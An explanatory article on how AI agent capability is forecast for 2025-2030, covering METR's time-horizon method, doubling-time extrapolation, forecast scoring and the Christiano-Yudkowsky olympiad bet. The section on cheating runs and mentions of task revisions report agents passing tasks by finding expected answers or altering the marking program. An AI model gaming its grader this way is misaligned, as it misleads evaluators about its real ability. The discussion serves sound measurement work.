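# How AI agent capability is forecast for 2025 to 2030, and how the forecasts have fared

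## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasts of AI agent capability predict what programs built on language models will be able to do, how reliably, and by when. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Officials, investors and research managers rely on these forecasts to some degree. Many of the forecasts cover 2025 to 2030. Nearly two of those years have passed, so some forecasts have reached their deadlines, and anyone can compare those with what happened.

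### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the record of the work so far. The model then receives the longer record and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when time or money runs out. Some scaffolds also let the model keep notes or start other agents ("subagents") to do parts of the task.

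A test result therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. The same model may fail with a poor scaffold and succeed with a good one, so if a forecast names only the model, people may later disagree about whether it came true.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and forecasters use the scores to draw trends. Both uses become limited when a benchmark saturates, meaning that models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with around 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4%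 in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s. Harder tests have since saturated too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

Scores on an old test and its replacement do not form a single trend that a forecaster can extend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from the 2010s. Someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

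### Success rate, task length and economic effect

A forecast that agents "will improve" may be about how often they succeed, how long a task they can manage, or how they affect the economy. These can change at different speeds, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes, and it means little without knowing which tasks were used. An agent that completes 70% of ten-minute errands is very different from one that completes 70% of week-long projects. A forecaster can instead fix a success rate and estimate how long a task can be before the agent drops below that rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this length the time horizon. It is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the same work, regardless of how long the agent takes. Second Thoughts points out that this puts very easy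 and very hard tests on one scale, since any task takes a person some amount of time.

A time horizon has to be stated with its success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A headline with only one of these figures would be accurate but would mislead readers about the other.

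Economic effects come later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when widely used products contain it and when productivity or employment measurably changes. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that lag is a poor guide to how long AI's will be, but it shows that a lag can exist. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

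Survey answers vary widely with the milestone being forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Deployment accounts for some of this 69-year gap, and wording probably does too, since different phrasings of the same definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

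### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Task length has tended to grow by multiplication, and forecasters usually describe its pace by a doubling time, the calendar time in which the length doubles. Suppose that an agent can complete one-hour tasks today and that the doubling time is six months. It will manage two hours after six months, four after a year, eight after eighteen months and 16 after two years. In general:

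length after *t* months = starting length × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

On an ordinary chart these points stay near the bottom and then rise steeply. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to 16, and the points fall on a straight line. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a straight line on METR's chart, which uses this scale, means exponential growth. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is getting shorter.

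Modest disagreements about the doubling time lead to large disagreements about the outcome. If the doubling time is four months rather than six, two years contain six doublings rather than four, and the agent in the example reaches 64 hours (eight working days of a person's labour) rather than 16 (two working days).

### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives a single value, such as "the best agent will score 80% on this test on 31 December 2027". It is easy to check, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. If it is scored only as right or wrong, a miss of one percentage point counts the same as a miss of 40.

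A probability distribution spreads probability over all the possible values, but readers usually see only its median or a range. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a distribution for the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI system with human-level ability across most work). Sarma and colleagues report that its median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A median of 2033 leaves half the probability after 2033, so quoting it as "Metaculus expects AGI in 2033" turns the distribution into a point forecast. If AGI arrived in 2029 or 2040, that would not show the distribution to be wrong.

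A scenario is a story in which one development leads to the next, with dates attached. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known example. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. It therefore makes more sense to score each claim separately than to ask whether the whole story came true.

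A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else does, such as "if spending on data centres halves in 2027, the doubling time will exceed a year". Sarma and colleagues want more of these. They argue that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance does not help an official who needs to know whether a given policy would change that chance. But if spending does not halve in 2027, the forecast cannot be scored.

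### Calibration, coverage and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. If a third of the questions in a contest usually resolve "yes", a person who answers 33% to every question will be well calibrated, but the answers won't distinguish the more likely events from the less likely ones.

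For quantities such as scores, dates and task lengths, calibration is measured by interval coverage, the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. Intervals stated at 80% should contain about eight outcomes in ten. If they contain only five, the forecaster was overconfident, and if they contain every outcome in a long series, the intervals were too wide. Width should be checked whatever the coverage, because a range from one minute to one century would contain almost any task length.

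Sometimes the outcome is itself uncertain. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A forecast of 8 to 20 hours would count as correct against the central estimate, even though the true value might be well outside that range.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rates probabilities for events that either happen or do not. Write each probability as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some contests add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Here is an invented forecaster with three questions about the coming year:

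| Event | *p* | Outcome *o* | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent passes a named coding test | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| An agent books trips on live websites with 95% success | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| An agent runs a small web shop for a month unaided | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. If the agent had failed the coding test, the square for that question would have been 0.81 and the Brier score would have risen to 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

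The score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same questions, because some questions are nearly certain from the start. Twenty questions about AI in a single year may also all depend on whether overall progress was fast or slow, so a good score on them may reflect one lucky guess. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has a track record on AGI itself, and that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

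### How a forecast escapes scoring

Vague terms can keep a forecast from being proved wrong. A common definition of AGI is systems that can do "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Hedging words such as "could" have the same effect. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". That sentence would still be true if powerful AI did not come in 2026.

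A forecast without a date may never be settled. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the view that language models will reach human-level intelligence, said in 2024 that such intelligence would take "several years if not a decade", and added that the distribution had a long tail. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it means that no particular year could prove him wrong.

Forecasters may also change the criterion after the result is known. Suppose a sceptic predicts that no agent will pass a test by December, an agent passes it in October, and the sceptic replies that the test never measured reasoning. That objection may have merit. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing answer options of MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data included test questions. But the prediction was still wrong by its original criterion,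 and the sceptic should have raised the objection when making it. Optimists can also change the criterion, by replacing a missed target with an easier one or by counting a result that needed a scaffold built for the test.

Forecasting platforms guard against these problems by specifying, before anyone forecasts, exactly what will count as "yes" and by when. But a criterion precise enough to check is usually narrower than the idea behind it, and so easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates for AGI earlier than survey dates.

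### What agents could do in early 2025 and in November 2026

At the start of 2025 the newest kind of system was the "reasoning model", which works through a problem in text before it answers. According to Lee, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could handle programming tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could write a complex program in one go and succeeded about half the time on 50-minute tasks. But Second Thoughts noted that the same model failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles that a person can often solve in a few minutes. The model did well on tasks with clear instructions, an automatic check at the end and no other people to deal with.

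By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra just behind, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Anthropic's main demonstration of Fable was an operating system that the model built. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes how an engineer started Fable in an empty folder and it then directed more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The prototype boots on a laptop and has drivers, file storage, windows and an installer. Another team of 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check line by line.

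OpenAI aimed Astra at office and scientific work, such as valuation workbooks, investment memos and legal assignments that draw on several documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third wrong at least once. OpenAI also places Astra ahead of Fable on a test of multistep professional work, but Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded from Fable's score nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced it.

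Nearly all of this comes from the companies that sell the models. They chose the demonstrations, so these don't show how often agents succeed. Evidence from daily work suggests more modest abilities. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from usage data inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage far shorter tasks than the benchmark charts imply. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard that research at the company still advances mainly through people working with AI's help, but that there are signs fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

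## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured and extrapolated?

METR's time horizon is the starting point for many forecasts about AI agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, though the essay itself argues the opposite. METR reduces about a thousand pass-or-fail results for each model to a single length of time. Forecasters then draw a line through the lengths for successive models and extend it. Both steps involve choices, and defensible choices produce forecasts for the end of 2030 that differ by a factor of a thousand.

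### From tasks to a success curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current figures, describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. They come from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of very short software tasks. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result. A task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

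METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than it would have in an ordinary average. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports about four attempts per task. Where METR has no usable timing, it relies on an expert's estimate or on the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

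METR next tries out scaffolds on a small development set, chooses one, and removes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. A run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text processed. METR uses software and staff to check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and reviewers rescore those runs. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, but the time horizon does not account for this.

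To combine the runs, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. Write *t* for the human time in minutes and *p* for the agent's chance of success. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula is:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The number *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) is zero. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds by *b*. Logistic regression finds the *a* and *b* that best match the observed successes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, which would otherwise dominate the fit. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among 228 tasks.

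At a 50% chance the odds are even and the log-odds are zero, so *a* equals *b* · log₂(*t*). Solving for *t* gives:

50% horizon = 2^(*a*/*b*)

For example, the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 can be recovered from The Decoder's two figures for it, 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. There are 3.42 doublings between 27 and 289 minutes, so *b* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41, and *a* is about 3.31.

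| Human time | log₂(*t*) | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 3.31 | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 4.75 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 5.91 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 8.17 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8.91 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 24 hours | 10.49 | −0.94 | 28% |

The curve of success rate against task length is shallow, so a small change in success rate makes a large difference to the horizon. Opus 4.5 succeeds on 50% of tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. If a later model with the same slope succeeded on 60% of them, its horizon would be twice as long.

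METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line through the models that were the best of their time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. METR also found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

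### From the first suite to the update of November 2026

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The suite behind METR's first series, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took a person eight hours or more. Those were enough to measure the models of early 2025, but by December the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours. METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited data.

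In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could easily cheat. The new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the horizons of five of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
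|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The interval for Opus 4.5 became much narrower, but the estimate for the older model in the table fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on the first suite, or once every 6.2 months. The same two models give 5.9 doublings on the second suite, or one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

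METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and it compared the two systems on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 under the new software, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the revision in its series to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small part to the software. But o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under the old system, which suggests that some models are sensitive to their scaffold.

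Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, and METR's first estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following chance patterns too closely. By April the estimate was about 12 hours, still twice that for GPT-5.2, which was released two months before Opus 4.6. The interval around the estimate was so wide that Lee could not say whether progress had sped up or the measurement had varied by chance, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

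To estimate where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs results on both sides of that point, but it had too few tasks that the best agents fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build much longer ones. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. The chart had no estimates for some other strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

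METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America also writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is closer to what METR found once it gave recent models more weight.

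### The doubling time depends on the years in the fit

METR's January release reports doubling times for three periods, in days:

| Models in the fit | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197, with 1.0 values for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

"The METR trend" can therefore refer to doubling times from about three months to more than six. A fit over many years averages a slow early period with a fast recent one. Starting the fit in 2024 captures the recent pace better, but the result rests on few models and METR gives no confidence interval for it. Rounding also changes the quoted figure, as METR describes 196 days as seven months when it is closer to six and a half.

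Other analysts' estimates of the doubling time also vary with the period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 210 days for the whole history, 185 for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster growth, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether firms will write their own software instead of buying it, used METR data up to October 2026 and estimated 129 days for the period since 2023. That is nearly the same as METR's January figure, so the models added in between barely changed the estimate for that period.

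The faster pace since 2024 may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold under the old trend. (Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, while METR's doubling time of 89 days would mean seventeenfold a year.) It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding. A company can expand it for a while by shifting computing power from other training, but eventually the total budget has to grow.

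Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up, at least at one company. Infobae reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible. If other companies sped up as well, a doubling time from the earlier period would be too long for a forecast that starts now.

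### Extending the line to the end of 2030

An extrapolation needs a starting length and a doubling time. In May 2026 the best agent stood at about 16 hours, the limit of what METR's suite could measure. If its successors kept doubling that every four months, the best horizon would have been about 36 hours by the end of September. The calculation here assumes 40 hours, one working week. There are 51 months from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2030, so:

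horizon at the end of 2030 = 40 hours × 2^(51/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, task length doubles 14.2 times, growing from 40 hours to about 740,000 hours, or about 370 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. If the doubling time is seven months, it doubles only 7.3 times and reaches about three years of work.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
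|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's rounded trend since 2019 | about 3 work-years |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | about 75 work-years |
| 3.6 months | Time Horizon 1.0, since 2024 | about 370 work-years |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | about 3,800 work-years |

The starting length matters much less. If the best agent's task length in September 2026 had really been 16 hours, agents would reach any given length 1.3 doublings later. That is less than five months if the length doubles every 3.6 months, and about nine months if it doubles every seven.

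Nearer milestones are more useful for checking which trend line is right. Agents reach a 50% horizon of one work-year around June 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and around January 2030 if it doubles every seven months. A measurement in mid-2028 should distinguish the two, provided that METR or someone else has long enough tasks.

No single person could be timed on a task of 370 work-years, which is about nine whole careers. A team could do it, but its total would include time spent on meetings and handovers and would depend on the team's size. METR also requires that a task not split into independent pieces, which is a problem because people normally organise very large projects by splitting them up. A result of 370 work-years is better read as a sign that the line has left the range in which human time is a usable unit. Malo and colleagues label the result an extrapolation,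 not a forecast of what customers will do.

### Few long tasks, and few people timed on them

The longest tasks have the most influence on the estimates for the newest models, and they are the weakest part of the data. METR successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in the first suite. The lengths of the other long tasks are estimated. Across all lengths, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without a valid human timing at 29%.

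*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a lower count of 19 tasks longer than eight hours in the dataset used for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few tasks, a few results can change the estimate by hours. The essay still argues that the measured horizon was, if anything, too low, because agents had by then built web browsers and compilers, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. However, these projects were selected demonstrations, which don't measure how often agents succeed.

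If every human time in the suite were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the errors varied with task length. For example, if the one-hour tasks were timed correctly but those listed at 16 hours really took eight, a measured rise from one hour to 16 over 16 months would suggest that the horizon doubled every four months. In fact it would have doubled three times, or once every 5.3 months. Expert guesses of task times could well err in this way or in the opposite direction, and it is hard to tell without more timings of long tasks.

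Witkin argues that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers on contrived tasks, so the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR does describe a select group, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also concedes that its times are probably longer than someone who already knows the project would need, and it suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

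The objection about the sample is strongest against the absolute figures. Different people might well have produced a horizon of two hours where METR reports four. The objection is weaker against the trend, for the reason given above, unless the bias grows with the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time on this suite strongly predicts how hard a task is for AI models, which is some evidence that the times don't mainly reflect which people were timed.

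Witkin's criticism that the tasks are contrived is harder to address by timing people more accurately. He cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: they can be marked automatically, involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalise mistakes. METR accepts this, and its researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the lengths of task that agents could complete differed greatly between fields. In video understanding, the time a task took humans poorly predicted whether the AI would succeed, so a time horizon meant little there.

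### What success half the time means

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the chances that the curve predicts. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, and a user who knows which tasks suit the agent can choose ones where it succeeds much more than half the time.

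In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold itself. He argues that generative AI's main problem is unreliability, which a chart based on succeeding only half the time does not address. He also rejects the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because although the suite had run out of hard enough tasks at 50% success, there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%.

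METR replies that measuring a horizon at a 99% success rate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. If a task's scoring program is broken, every agent fails it, which hardly affects the 50% horizon but ruins a measurement that allows only one failure in a hundred attempts. METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

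If that expectation holds, the 50% series is a fair guide to the rate of growth, and Marcus's criticism applies to what people infer from the series' level. A company that needs an agent to be right nearly every time should not plan around the 50% figure. But METR has no measurements at 95% or 99% reliability, so similar growth is an assumption for the uses that demand the most reliability.

Marcus also thinks that much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters, checking programs and better harnesses, and that it does not prove larger language models will continue the trend. METR tests a model and its scaffold together, so time horizons cannot show how much each contributed. The distinction matters to forecasters mainly if one source of improvement is likely to run out before the other.

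### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In place of log₂(*t*) they used a flexible curve *f*:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never falls, and it is the same for all the AI models. A fuller version draws on item-response theory, the statistical method examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. In this version, a task can be easier or harder than its length suggests, and tasks from the same family can share part of that difference.

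The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

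To check that the new curve did more than fit old data more closely, the two statisticians split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, several of them based on the Brier score. By the central estimates, both of their versions did better than the best earlier method on all 12. The improvement came largely from GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

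Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's trend. They calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's trend line therefore appears to track ability well, but the conversion of ability into human time is less certain.

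An extrapolation to 2030 needs that translation. The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond that. A small improvement could take agents from week-long tasks to month-long ones if the longer tasks are scarcely harder. But if month-long tasks demand something that week-long tasks do not, the horizon could stall even while ability kept rising. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues, and they recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside any future horizons.

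Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He writes that a benchmark can usually rank models correctly, but a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. Without an axis on which equal distances mean equal gains, we can't clearly tell whether progress is accelerating. METR tried to supply such an axis by measuring tasks by how long they take humans, and outside the flat stretch this has worked tolerably well for tasks of up to about a day.

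### Runs in which the agent cheats

Some agents pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the program that marks them. METR looks for such runs and has reviewers rescore them, but it has to choose how to score them. It could count a cheating run as a failure because the agent did not do the task, count it as a success because the marking program accepted it, or discard it because it doesn't show what the agent would have done without cheating.

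A hypothetical example shows how much the scoring of cheating can affect an agent's measured horizon. Suppose that in six runs on eight-hour tasks, an agent succeeds twice without cheating, cheats twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are discarded and 67% if they count as successes. With a curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding 50% horizons would be about 2.4 hours, 8 hours and 26 hours. That tenfold range is more than three doublings, or about a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. A forecaster who plots a horizon for an agent that cheats often therefore also needs to state how those runs were scored.

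## Do agent capabilities grow along a curve or in jumps?

Extending a trend line to 2030 only makes sense if agents improve along a curve. People who hold this view expect each strong system to be only slightly better than the one before it, because many groups work on the same problems and adopt improvements as they find them. A forecaster who tracks the right measure should see a new ability coming. People who expect jumps think that a new method, or a modest increase in size, can give a system an ability that earlier systems lacked entirely, so a trend line fitted to those systems would not predict it.

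We can tell a curve from a jump by checking whether new results land near the line that forecasters drew before seeing them. Speed alone isn't enough to tell, because even a time horizon that doubles every three months follows a curve that someone could draw in advance.

### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early researchers on AI safety, debated this in 2021. Christiano expected continuous progress and Yudkowsky expected abrupt gains. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky replied in part that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, but not at the time. This is a difficulty for forecasters, who cannot use a curve that nobody identifies until afterwards.

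Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a question that they disagreed about and that would be answered soon. Yudkowsky named outcomes he thought more likely under Christiano's view than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends, but a bet on that could take decades to settle.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits.

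Google and OpenAI both reported gold-medal results in July 2025. According to a comment below Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved "yes" and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky therefore won, but both men had thought the event unlikely. On this one question, Christiano's squared error was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have had.

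Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky's probability for gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one bit, which would double the odds in favour of his judgement. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both expected that outcome.

He also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, from 30% to about 50%. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether trends can be extrapolated, because there was almost no earlier trend in olympiad results to extend. His argument for continuity was also about crowded fields, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

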